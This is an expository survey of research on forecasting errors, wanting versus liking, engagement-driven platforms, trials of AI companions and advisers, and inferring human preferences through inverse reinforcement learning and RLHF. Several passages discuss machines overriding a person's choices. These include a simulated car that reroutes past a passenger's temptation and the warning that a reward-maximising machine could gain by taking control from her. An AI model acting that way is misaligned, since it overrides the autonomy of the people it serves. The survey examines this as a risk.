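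Suppose a warm coat is worth 10 to her on a freezing day and 2 on a mild one, and α is 0.4. If she shops on a freezing day, she expects the coat to be worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 on mild days, more than twice its real value. If she shops on a mild day, she expects it to be worth only 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 on freezing days. She is therefore too eager to buy in cold weather and too reluctant in mild weather. These errors don't cancel out if she has many chances to buy and returning the coat is a nuisance, because a single cold day can lead her to buy it.

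Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, looked for this error in real orders of cold-weather items. They estimated that a customer was 3.95% more likely to return an item if the temperature was 30°F (17°C) lower on the day they ordered it. The effect is small, but it is what we would expect if some customers bought for the weather that day and later regretted it.

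Larger markets show similar patterns. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* uses more than 40 million vehicle transactions and finds that sales of convertibles, four-wheel drives and black cars depend heavily on the weather at the time of purchase. *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables* finds that on hot days people buy more air conditioners, search less before buying and choose less efficient models. The study suggests that memory and attention can explain this without projection bias. Hot weather may remind people of air conditioners without making them misjudge how hot the rest of the summer will feel. Such reminders are a less likely explanation for the catalogue returns, because people who were reminded of a real need should not send the coat back.

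Loewenstein and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people who owned a coffee mug wanted an average of $6.37 to sell it, while people without one would pay an average of only $1.85. When asked to guess the other group's price, the owners said $3.93 and the non-owners $4.39. Both guesses were only a little more than halfway from the group's own price to the other group's, which corresponds to an α of about 0.45. A separate study found that people make the same error when predicting their own valuations. People who imagined owning a mug named a lower selling price than they asked for once they had it.

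The same error may affect judgements about illness. In a 1978 study, people without kidney disease predicted that life on dialysis would rate 0.39 on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health). Dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. The gap grew when other researchers made the scales more precise, which suggests that the two groups weren't just using the scale differently. Asking people to think carefully about how patients adapt sometimes brought their predictions closer to the patients' ratings.

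Projection bias is another reason people abandon plans. Loewenstein and colleagues give the example of a stressed student who starts smoking and intends to stop when she graduates. By then she is addicted and keeps smoking. She need not be present-biased, since her mistake is to predict her future cravings from her mild cravings as a new smoker.

### Choosing something other than happiness

Even a person with perfect forecasts might not choose the option that would make her happiest. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave people pairs of hypothetical options, such as low rent versus a short commute, or more friends versus more income. They asked which option people would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied with life. On average, the two answers matched 83% of the time.

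Economists who have studied the disagreements between people's two answers describe them as systematic, whereas random mistakes would produce about as many disagreements in one direction as in the other. The rate of agreement alone doesn't rule out random mistakes. If people always wanted the option they thought would make them happiest, but answered each question wrongly about 9.4% of the time, their two answers would agree 0.906² + 0.094² = 83% of the time.

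The other 17% are not necessarily mistakes. A woman who takes the better-paid job so that she can support her parents may be right that she would be happier in the other one. A machine that always steered her towards the option with the highest predicted happiness would override things she cares about. But such predictions are subject to projection bias, so we can't conclude from the 83% that people usually choose what will in fact make them happiest.

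### Wanting without liking

People can also feel drawn to something that they neither enjoy much nor expect to enjoy. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge explains this by separating "liking", the pleasure of an experience, from "wanting", the motivation to seek it out. Berridge, Terry Robinson and colleagues studied rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to each other. These rats stopped seeking food, but they still seemed to like sugar. When the researchers put it in their mouths, the rats made the facial movements that rats make when something tastes good. Robinson and Berridge think that in addiction, repeated drug use makes people want the drug more without making them like it more.

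Wanting and liking usually go together, but *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) points out that people sometimes continue to want an experience that they like less and less. In the terms used so far, liking is close to momentary utility, while wanting is one of the things that contribute to decision utility. Decision utility also reflects the reasons a person has thought about, such as supporting her parents.

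Wanting something without enjoying it calls for a different remedy from projection bias. Better information might stop someone from buying an unnecessary coat on a cold day, because she has a false belief about the future. But a more accurate forecast would not help someone who reaches for her phone for the fortieth time that day if she already knows she won't enjoy it.

### Why experience doesn't correct the errors

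Schwarz and Xu (2011), in *Why don't we learn from poor choices?*, propose that people often can't notice when an experience turns out differently from their forecast, because their memories agree with their expectations and their choices. A person expects to enjoy something, chooses it and later remembers enjoying it, even if she didn't. Before the 2000 US presidential election, for example, supporters of both candidates overestimated how much the result would affect their general happiness, and they later remembered having felt as strongly as they had predicted.

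A 1999 study by Rebecca Ratner, Barbara Kahn and Daniel Kahneman found that people remembered varied sequences of experiences more fondly than repetitive ones, even when they had enjoyed the varied ones less at the time.

*Decision-making with distorted memory* (Mitsokapas and Harris, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show how such errors can become permanent. In the model, a person repeatedly chooses between two options and remembers only the best experience each has given her, which is a simplified version of the peak-end rule. Each time, she is more likely to choose the option she remembers as better.

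Suppose a diner judges two restaurants by the best meal she remembers at each. The value of a meal follows an exponential distribution, so most meals are ordinary and a few are superb, with an average of 1 at the first restaurant and 1.2 at the second. After 100 meals at the first, her best one there will have a value of about 5.2 on average. After ten meals at the second, her best will average about 3.5. She therefore remembers the worse restaurant as the better one because she has eaten there more often. Every return visit gives her another chance of an even better memory of it, and if there is little randomness in her choices, she can end up going there for ever. Mitsokapas and Harris find that, with exponential distributions, a certain amount of randomness gives the best long-run results because it makes her keep trying both.

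The model leaves out bad meals, endings and forgetting, so we can't use it to predict how often people get stuck. But a recommendation system that offered her more of what she had chosen before would make her even less likely to try the second restaurant again.

### When longer use means less value

Online platforms have a lot of data on what people click and watch, but very little on whether they are glad they did. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask what happens when a platform sincerely tries to make its users happy but judges its success by how long they stay. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love the chips, or she may be hoping someone will take them away.

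In the model, each user has a reflective system, whose preferences count as the user's real ones, and an impulsive system that reacts only to the latest item. The user looks at a series of posts or videos. While she is still interested, each one is worth v̄ on average to her reflective system. Each item also takes time she could have spent on something else worth W. After each item, she stays interested with probability q. Once she loses interest, further items have no value to her.

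A user with only a reflective system would leave at that point. But the user in the model also has an impulsive system, and each item appeals to it with probability p. When an item does, she moves on to the next one without deciding whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness".

We can work out the value of a visit in two parts. She remains interested for an average of 1/(1−q) items and gains v̄ − W from each. She then stays for an average of p/(1−p) more items because of impulse, and loses W on each. The expected value of the visit is therefore

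(v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

and its expected length, in items, is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

If the value would be negative, her reflective system decides not to visit. A higher q makes visits longer and better, provided v̄ is greater than W, while a higher p makes them longer and worse.

For example, let W be 1, v̄ be 1.5 and q be 0.9, and suppose that at first nothing appeals to impulse. The platform can then change its content in different ways:

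| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0 | 0.929 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell the second row from the third. Its change has made visits 40% longer in both, but the user gains in the second row, while in the third she loses most of the value she had. If the platform responds to the longer visits in the third row by going further, it reaches the fourth, where a visit would be worth −4 and she stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to users who spend more and more time on a platform and then suddenly delete their accounts.

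Moreish content is not always bad, because what appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose raising p also raises the average value of each item, so that v̄ = 1.5 + p. The best visit for the user then has a p of about 0.68, lasts about 12 items and is worth about 9.7, nearly twice the value of the original. The longest visit she will accept has a p of about 0.93, lasts about 24 items and is worth nothing to her. Up to a point, the platform helps her by making its content more engaging, but it cannot work out where that point is from the length of her visits.

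This argument does not depend on platforms seeking profit. A browser extension that reordered posts purely for the user's benefit would have the same problem if it relied on the same data. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that platforms need at least some other information about how users experience their content.

The model assumes that the user can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth, but the research on forecasting suggests that people are less accurate than this. If she remembers her visits as better than they were, she may keep coming back even though they make her worse off. The sudden drop in use that might have alerted the platform would then never happen.

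### A month with a friendly chatbot

Kirk and colleagues tested whether wanting and liking diverge when people talk to an AI that behaves like a friend. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour in a particular direction. They applied it at five strengths to Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta. At one extreme, the model joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had its own experiences. At the other, it was cold and formal.

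The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five versions, and 1,996 of them had at least one conversation. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal and emotional matters or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had only one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

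After each conversation, participants rated how likeable and engaging the model was on a 100-point scale, as a measure of liking. They rated the relationship-seeking versions 5.4 points more likeable and 7.4 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. But the difference in ratings of how engaging the versions were shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, as participants tired slightly of the relationship-seeking versions and grew to like the relationship-avoiding ones more. They found the two equally helpful throughout.

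Each Friday, participants rated how far they agreed that they felt sad their conversations were over for the week, which was the main measure of wanting. Those with a relationship-seeking model scored six points higher. Sadness rose over the month in every group, and faster with the warmer versions. At the end of the month, people who had used the warmer versions also scored 5.8 points higher on inclination to seek AI companionship in future. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects on both liking and wanting, and the warmest version put some people off.

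On average over the month, relationship-seeking models improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.53 percentage points more than relationship-avoiding models did. This benefit faded with repetition, as mood after talking to relationship-seeking models declined by 0.12 points per session, or more than two points over the month. Mood after talking to relationship-avoiding models showed no clear decline.

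The warmer versions did not improve people's psychosocial health, which the researchers measured with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being. After a month, the difference between people with warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (margin of error −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These margins rule out anything more than a very small average benefit. People who had discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

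The evidence that wanting increased while liking fell is less clear. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot, and people can feel sad about losing something they simply enjoy. The researchers also paid participants to have a fixed number of conversations, so participants couldn't show that they wanted the chatbot more by using it more. The researchers did offer them unpaid time to say goodbye to it, and 44% accepted, but the rate was no higher overall for the warmer versions.

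Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of individual participants became sadder about their conversations ending even as they came to like the model less. They estimate that one more person will follow this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. They classified people only by whether each trend went up or down, not by how much. Since sadness rose on average in every group, even a slight fall in liking could put someone in this category, so the 23% is not a measure of how many people became dependent on the chatbot.

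The trial also can't show whether a month with a chatbot is better or worse than a month without one, because every randomised group talked to an AI. The people who had a single session are the closest thing to a comparison group, but they were in a separate trial. The trial didn't test what happens to people who use companions for hours a day, or who are already in distress.

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were more involved with chatbots at the start tended to remain so, and those who were more involved at the second survey had lower well-being, even after the researchers accounted for well-being at the first. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically explained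 much of the association. But the researchers measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which came first. Lonely people may turn to chatbots because they have little company. More than 60% of the original users also didn't take part in the second survey.

### Following advice that doesn't help

People may judge an AI adviser by whether its advice seems worth taking. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) compared that judgement with how people felt afterwards. In the trial, 2,302 British adults talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed their hobbies.

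Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal question said they had followed the model's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about hobbies. Even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

Right after talking, people who had discussed a personal question felt slightly worse than the control group, who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, there was no detectable difference in well-being. Giving the model information about the user made people slightly more likely to follow its advice (77.7% against 73.6%). Their well-being at follow-up was slightly higher than with unpersonalised advice, but no higher than in the control group.

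People who said they had followed the advice did report greater improvements in well-being than people who had not. The difference was at least as large among those who had only discussed hobbies, so it doesn't show that advice on personal problems had any special benefit. People already motivated to change their lives may be more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better three weeks later. The researchers also relied on people's own reports of whether they had followed the advice.

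The trial tested a single conversation, and general well-being may be too broad a measure to detect its effects. Good advice about a job application could be useful without making anyone measurably happier within three weeks. The trial had no comparison group that received advice from a person or had no conversation, so it can't show that AI advice is worse than the alternatives. It also doesn't establish that the advice is safe, because the researchers screened the model's messages and replaced any that looked harmful. Both this trial and the one on relationship-seeking AI used models much less capable than later ones.

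Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, observe that platforms rarely find out whether a conversation helped with the problem that led the user to start it. Asking users might not be enough. When Luettgau and colleagues asked people whether the advice had made them feel better, those who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not. A company with only those ratings could easily have concluded that its advice on personal problems was working. The researchers could see that it had no special benefit only because people who had talked about their hobbies gave the same answers.

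## Inferring what people want from what they do

A machine that learns what a person wants by watching her rather than asking her still has to decide which of her actions express what she wants and which are mistakes. In inverse reinforcement learning, it decides this using a model of how people choose their actions. If the model is wrong, more observation can make the machine more confident in the wrong reward function. If the machine assumes nothing about how people make mistakes, it can't work out what they want, however much behaviour it observes. Researchers have tried to learn people's errors from data, and have worked out when a slightly wrong model does little harm, but their solutions all depend on assumptions that can't be learned from behaviour alone.

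### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning works in four steps:

1. Describe the situation: the states a person can be in, the actions open to her in each, and where they lead.
2. List the reward functions she might have, with a prior probability P(R) for each.
3. Use the human model to calculate how likely a person with each reward function would be to behave as she did.
4. Update the probabilities with Bayes' rule: P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R).

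A machine could copy a person's behaviour instead of inferring what she wants, but it would also copy her mistakes, and it would have no example to follow in situations where it had never observed her.

The most common human model is Boltzmann rationality, which gives the probability that she takes action a in state s as

P(a | s) = e^(βQ(s,a)) / Σ_b e^(βQ(s,b)).

Q(s,a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a and then acts optimally, and the sum runs over all the actions b available to her. The probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. With two actions, the formula is the one already used for noisy choices between gambles.

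The naive hyperbolic discounter from earlier joins a gym and then goes home. Joining lowers her utility by 1, exercising lowers it by 16, and the later benefit raises it by 30. Suppose a machine is given the first two numbers but not the benefit, B. It models her as Boltzmann-rational, with a β of 1, and as giving the future full weight. Under this model, if B were 30, exercising would be worth 14 more to her than going home, and the chance of her going home after joining would be less than one in a million.

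The table compares this model with one that has the same noise but correctly treats her as a naive hyperbolic discounter. Each figure is the probability that she would join and then go home, as she did.

| Benefit of exercise (B) | Boltzmann-rational model | Naive hyperbolic model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.0000008 | 0.53 |
| 40 | Almost 0 | 0.02 |

With the first model, the machine finds her behaviour over 300,000 times more probable if exercise does nothing for her than if B has its true value. It concludes that she joined by accident and has no interest in getting fit. If she did the same at ten gyms, it would become more certain. With the second model, its best estimate of B is about 29.

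### Doughnuts on the way to the café

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a machine that considers several models of a person at once. In their example, Alice and Beth each walk through a small town to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a doughnut shop, and she goes in. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop and reaches the café.

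The model gives an action a in state s, at a delay of d from the present, the expected utility

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action she expects to take there. Naive and sophisticated planners differ only in how they predict a′. Alice is naive and expects to choose it with the weights she has now, as if the next step were still a delay of d + 1 away. Beth is sophisticated and knows that, when she gets there, she will choose with a delay of 0.

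Alice's detour shows roughly how much she values the café relative to the doughnuts. Suppose that k is 1, and that the doughnuts are three steps from her starting point and the café five. She sets out for the café only if its value divided by 6 is more than the doughnuts' value divided by 4, so the café must be worth more than 1.5 times as much. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnuts are immediate and the café is two steps away, so she gives in only if the café is worth less than three times as much. A machine that assumed she was rational would have to treat her route as a mistake, because someone who wanted doughnuts could have gone to a nearer branch of the same shop.

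People also act on false beliefs. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have been heading there, not knowing it was closed. The machine therefore assigns probabilities to combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rate, type of planner and amount of noise. A few actions are rarely enough to identify one combination.

Evans and colleagues compared the machine's conclusions with people's. They showed 120 people evidence that the walker preferred the café, then asked them to rate explanations of the two walks. These participants gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. Other participants, who had not seen this evidence, wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than time inconsistency, and the machine also ranked those explanations higher.

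In the last experiment, 50 judges saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once, taking the long route that time. The machine gave a probability of 59% that this person really preferred the café, and 54% of the judges thought so. The figures are close, but 54% of 50 people is hardly different from an even split. The judges might also be wrong, since nobody knows the true tastes of an invented person. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard than human judgement.

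A machine can also act on such conclusions. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) simulates a car taking a passenger to a vegan restaurant. The passenger takes control to stop for doughnuts, and the car infers from this how steeply the passenger discounts the future. On later trips, the car takes a slightly longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. The passenger accepts the detour if taking control requires enough effort.

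### One behaviour and several explanations

Evans and colleagues' machine chooses among a few kinds of planner that its designers specified. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a machine could learn if it had no information about how people plan. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. The machine observes only π = p(R), which is what she would do in every possible situation. They assume that the machine is given π in full, so more observation can't help.

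The machine then has to split π into a planner and a reward function, and there are too many ways to do it. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour regardless. Here are four explanations of the woman at the gym, with what each would mean for a machine trying to help her:

| Explanation | What she wants | How she plans | How to help |
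|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | To join and then go home | Always picks the best action | Renew her membership and leave her at home |
| Anti-rational | The exact opposite | Always picks the worst action | Stop her joining, or make her exercise if she has |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Acts the same whatever her rewards | Nothing helps or harms her |
| Naive hyperbolic | The benefit of exercise | Makes plans and drops them | Get her to the gym |

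The first three explanations fit anyone's behaviour. The rational one assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The anti-rational one reverses the sign of every reward and has her choose the worst option instead of the best. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a related theorem that, whatever the machine does, under some reward function that fits the behaviour it will fall short of the best possible result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

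When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. The first three explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. Any program that contains her planner and her reward function can also compute her behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines then turn that behaviour into the rational, the indifferent or the anti-rational explanation. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because in a specially invented one the true explanation could be a single character.

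Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is longer than these three, because it has to specify the size of every bias. It would have to include, for example, that irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for something, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even without this conjecture, simplicity can't single out the true explanation, because reversing the signs of both the true planner and the true reward function produces an explanation of almost exactly the same length.

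The choice between explanations matters even if they predict the same behaviour, because a machine that serves someone uses the reward function to decide what to do for her. In the table, the same behaviour leads to four different kinds of help. The choice wouldn't matter if we only wanted predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two scientific theories make identical predictions, no data will ever separate them, so we can use either to make predictions.

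People can judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or an obvious mistake, which they call normative assumptions. These can be quite weak. If we assume that people are usually better than chance at getting what they want, we can rule out the anti-rational and indifferent explanations. But that leaves the explanation that the person is rational and never makes a mistake, so the machine also needs some idea of what a mistake looks like.

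The simulated car could steer its passenger past the doughnuts because it had a good model of the passenger's weakness. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that even when a machine has found a person's right reward function, if it only maximises that function and she is bad at doing so herself, it will do better by taking control away from her. Nothing in the split between planner and reward function represents her right to make her own decisions.

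### Knowing the bias exactly

A machine may be unable to work out what is best for a person even if it knows exactly how she plans, including her discount function and how noisy her choices are. Skalse and Abate proved this in 2025 for people who do not discount exponentially.

These two reward functions for the gym show how it can happen:

| | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
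| Joining | −1 | +1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Later benefit | 30 | 0 |
| Going home | 0 | 0 |
| Value of joining, at the start | +1 | +1 |
| Value of exercising, once she has joined | −1 | −1 |
| Best plan without discounting | Join and exercise | Join and go home |

The first belongs to the woman already described, and the second to someone who likes having a membership card and mildly dislikes exercise. If both women are naive and discount by 1/(1+t), each values joining at 1 more than going home and, once she has joined, values exercising at 1 less than not exercising. The Boltzmann formula depends only on such differences, so the two women behave identically, including how often they slip, and a machine could never tell them apart by watching them. Yet to carry out the best undiscounted plan for each, it should take the first woman to the gym and leave the second at home.

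Earlier, the machine could estimate B because it already knew the fee and the cost of exercise. Here it has to infer all the rewards at once, and the two choices it sees are not enough.

Skalse and Abate describe exactly what we can't infer about the reward functions of naive and sophisticated planners from their behaviour. In each state, we can add the same amount to the value of every available action without changing their probabilities. There is always a reward function that produces the new values, so we can't rule it out by observing behaviour. This ambiguity can do harm if the machine plans with a different discount function from the person's, but not if it uses the same one, because then the best action in each state stays the same.

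Their broadest theorem covers nearly every environment, since it requires only that the person's actions affect her chances of reaching at least one later state. Suppose a machine must find the best plan under exponential discounting with a factor of γ. Then every reward function the person might have is matched by another that predicts the same behaviour but has a different best plan, unless γ equals the weight she gives to the next step relative to the present one. A second theorem covers people whose discounting matches γ at the first step but departs from it later, and shows only that the problem arises in some environments.

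The broader theorem also applies when the person and the machine both discount exponentially but at different rates, so time inconsistency is not the only possible cause. In that case the machine could adopt the person's rate, whereas no exponential rate will match a hyperbolic discounter.

The theorems assume a finite number of states and actions, and episodes that end within a fixed number of steps, because hyperbolic weights add up to infinity over an endless future. They also assume that the person's noise follows the Boltzmann formula, that the machine observes her in only one environment, and that any reward function is possible. A real machine could do better by observing her in different situations, such as when a friend offers her a free gym pass, or by ruling out strange reward functions in advance. The theorems also don't measure how much worse the wrong plan would be. But they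 do make Armstrong and Mindermann's problem harder to escape, since even an accurate account of someone's biases may not be enough to work out what they want.

### Learning the biases from data

One response is to let a machine learn how people plan instead of giving it a model of human planning. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) illustrate the risk of choosing a model with a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects to finish in two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A machine that attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

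Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the planner, then used it to infer rewards from behaviour. They avoided the impossibility result by assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and adding one of two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the machine the person's rewards in some tasks, so that it could learn her biases there. In the other, they assumed that she was close to rational, and trained the network to imitate a rational planner before adjusting it to her behaviour.

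They tested both versions on 12 kinds of simulated person moving around a grid, including naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted people and people who misjudged risks. The score was the reward a machine would earn by acting on what it had inferred, as a percentage of the maximum. On average, machines that learned the biases scored 89.5% with some known rewards and 86.4% with the near-rational start. Machines with the same kind of network scored 79.7% when they assumed people were noisily rational and 67.0% when they assumed perfect rationality. With neither known rewards nor the near-rational start, the average for machines that learned the biases fell to 2.6%, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest.

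The gain from learning the biases was smaller than the loss from using a neural network to plan. When the simulated people made no random errors, a conventional exact planner that assumed they were rational beat both learning methods for every bias. But it did badly when their choices were noisy, scoring only 9% for people who were otherwise rational. Shah and colleagues expected better networks to close the gap, and the performance of networks in 2019 is a poor guide to what they can do now, but the assumptions would still be necessary with better networks.

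The test was also easy to score well on. Shah and colleagues suggest that a machine could do so just by finding the most rewarding square and staying there, because a biased person often ends up there anyway. This shortcut would fail for the woman with the gym membership, because she never reaches her best outcome.

### When irrational behaviour is more revealing

If a machine has the right model, a person's biases can make her preferences easier to infer. Ignoring noise, a naive hyperbolic discounter joins the gym but then goes home without exercising only if the benefit is worth between 27 and 32. With the same benefit, someone who gave the future its full weight would join and exercise, so the machine would learn only that the benefit is worth more than 17.

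Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect in simulations. In one, a driver who planned well ahead merged between two other cars whether or not they cared a great deal about speed. A driver who looked only a few steps ahead went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and merged otherwise. A machine watching the driver estimated which of four possible reward functions was the true one. It gave the true one a probability of about 25% after watching the far-sighted driver, the same as guessing, and about 50% after watching the most short-sighted driver.

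They also tried eight kinds of bias in small, randomly generated problems, including an extreme form of duration neglect in which people cared only about the most intense moment of an episode. Every bias except one modelled on prospect theory had some strength at which a machine that knew the bias learned more than it could have from a rational person.

The advantage disappears if the machine has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues had it assume that these biased people were noisily rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was often enough to beat that assumption. This is encouraging, because psychologists know more about which biases people have than about how strong they are in any one person. But each simulated person had only one bias, whereas real people have many at once,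 some of them still undiscovered.

### How wrong the model can be

No model of human behavior will be perfect, so it matters how much small errors in the model distort what we infer about people's wants. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one about this.

The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any human model and any set of observed actions, there could be a person who differs from the model as little as we like in every situation, but whose rewards the machine estimates badly. Hong and colleagues constructed this person by changing her behaviour only at the exact actions the machine happened to observe, and a real person is very unlikely to differ from the model in that way.

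The encouraging result rules out such coincidences. If θ* stands for the person's true rewards and θ̃ for the machine's estimate, then on average

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D.

D measures how far the model's predictions are from her behaviour in the situations she meets. The number c is larger when behaviour changes more sharply with rewards. Halving D halves the limit on the squared error. The main condition, log-concavity, roughly means that as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less attractive can't become more attractive again. Hong and colleagues show that some simple navigation problems break this condition.

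The limit can be too loose to be useful. They calculate how large D could be when a person is more short-sighted than the model assumes. If she has four possible actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, and the model assumes 0.99, their formula guarantees only that D is below 720. D is 0 for a perfect model and at most 1.4 for one that guesses at random among the four actions. The real error may well be small, but the formula doesn't show that it is.

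Hong and colleagues also assume that enough correctly interpreted behaviour would identify the true rewards, which excludes the ambiguity described by Armstrong and Mindermann and by Skalse and Abate. Their limit on the harm from a wrong model therefore applies only where a perfect model would have identified the true rewards, and it doesn't contradict either of the other results.

The researchers tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players' combined behaviour, and a second machine had to infer the pad's location from that behaviour. As they changed the second machine's model of the human from a near-perfect pilot to the imitated players, its errors shrank steadily, and they saw no sign that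 a nearly correct model could produce a terrible answer. The case was simple because the machine had to infer only one number and already knew that the players were trying to land.

### Evidence beyond behaviour

If a machine can't tell what someone wants from her behaviour, it could look at how she reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is playing very confidently. She may want to win money or to flatter Bob by losing to him. In this hand, those goals are opposites, but either could lead her to call Bob's bet. She might call because she wants the money and her cards make her likely to win, or because she wants to lose and Bob's confidence suggests that he will win.

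If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose, but only if we knew what the parts of the program represented. A variable labelled "probability of winning" might stand for something else, and a brain has no labels. In practice, we would watch Alice play when she already knew Bob's cards, though we would still rely on our assumptions about how people behave to interpret what she did.

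A machine can also study people in tasks where their goals are known, as Shah and colleagues' machine did in some of its tasks. It could measure a person's errors in a game with a stated goal, then allow for them when interpreting her other behavior. This requires her errors to be similar across tasks, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be. In the Berkeley experiment, a person's present bias about effort was almost unrelated to her present bias about money.

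The obvious alternative is to ask her. If the woman says she wishes she had gone to the gym, most of us would take this as good evidence that she wants to exercise. But her words are also behaviour, and a perfectly anti-rational person could have said the same, so the machine has to assume that people usually know what they want and say so. This is much more plausible than assuming that everything they do is for the best, but errors in memory and forecasting limit this assumption too. She may wrongly predict that she would enjoy the gym, or misremember how much she enjoyed it last year.

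## What an AI learns from ratings, and when they are given

With RLHF, developers ask people to rate an AI's outputs instead of inferring their preferences from their behavior. Developers still need an assumption about how raters reach their answers. The standard assumption is that raters add up the value of every moment, which the students in the cold-water experiment did not do. The timing of the question also matters, because a rater may change her mind after she learns how things turned out or forgets how they felt.

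### The comparison model

Suppose a rater watches two clips of a robot's behaviour, σ₁ and σ₂, and says which she prefers. The usual model of her answer is the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[R(σ₁) − R(σ₂)])).

Here R(σ) is the sum of the rewards at each step of the clip, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. This is the same formula as for noisy choices between gambles, with summed reward in place of expected utility. If the sums are equal, she is equally likely to choose either clip. She chooses the clip with the higher sum 73% of the time if the difference is 1, and 95% of the time if it is 3.

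The learner has to work out the rewards from her answers. It usually starts with a neural network that gives each step an arbitrary reward, then adjusts the network to make the answers she gave as probable as possible. In a second stage of training, the AI learns the behavior that earns the most of this reward.

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, point out that using the sum means assuming that the rater judges each step independently, then adds up her judgements accurately and with equal weight. They say this assumption is justified by its simplicity and mathematical convenience, not by psychological evidence. Standard reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, so existing algorithms can use a learned reward in that form directly.

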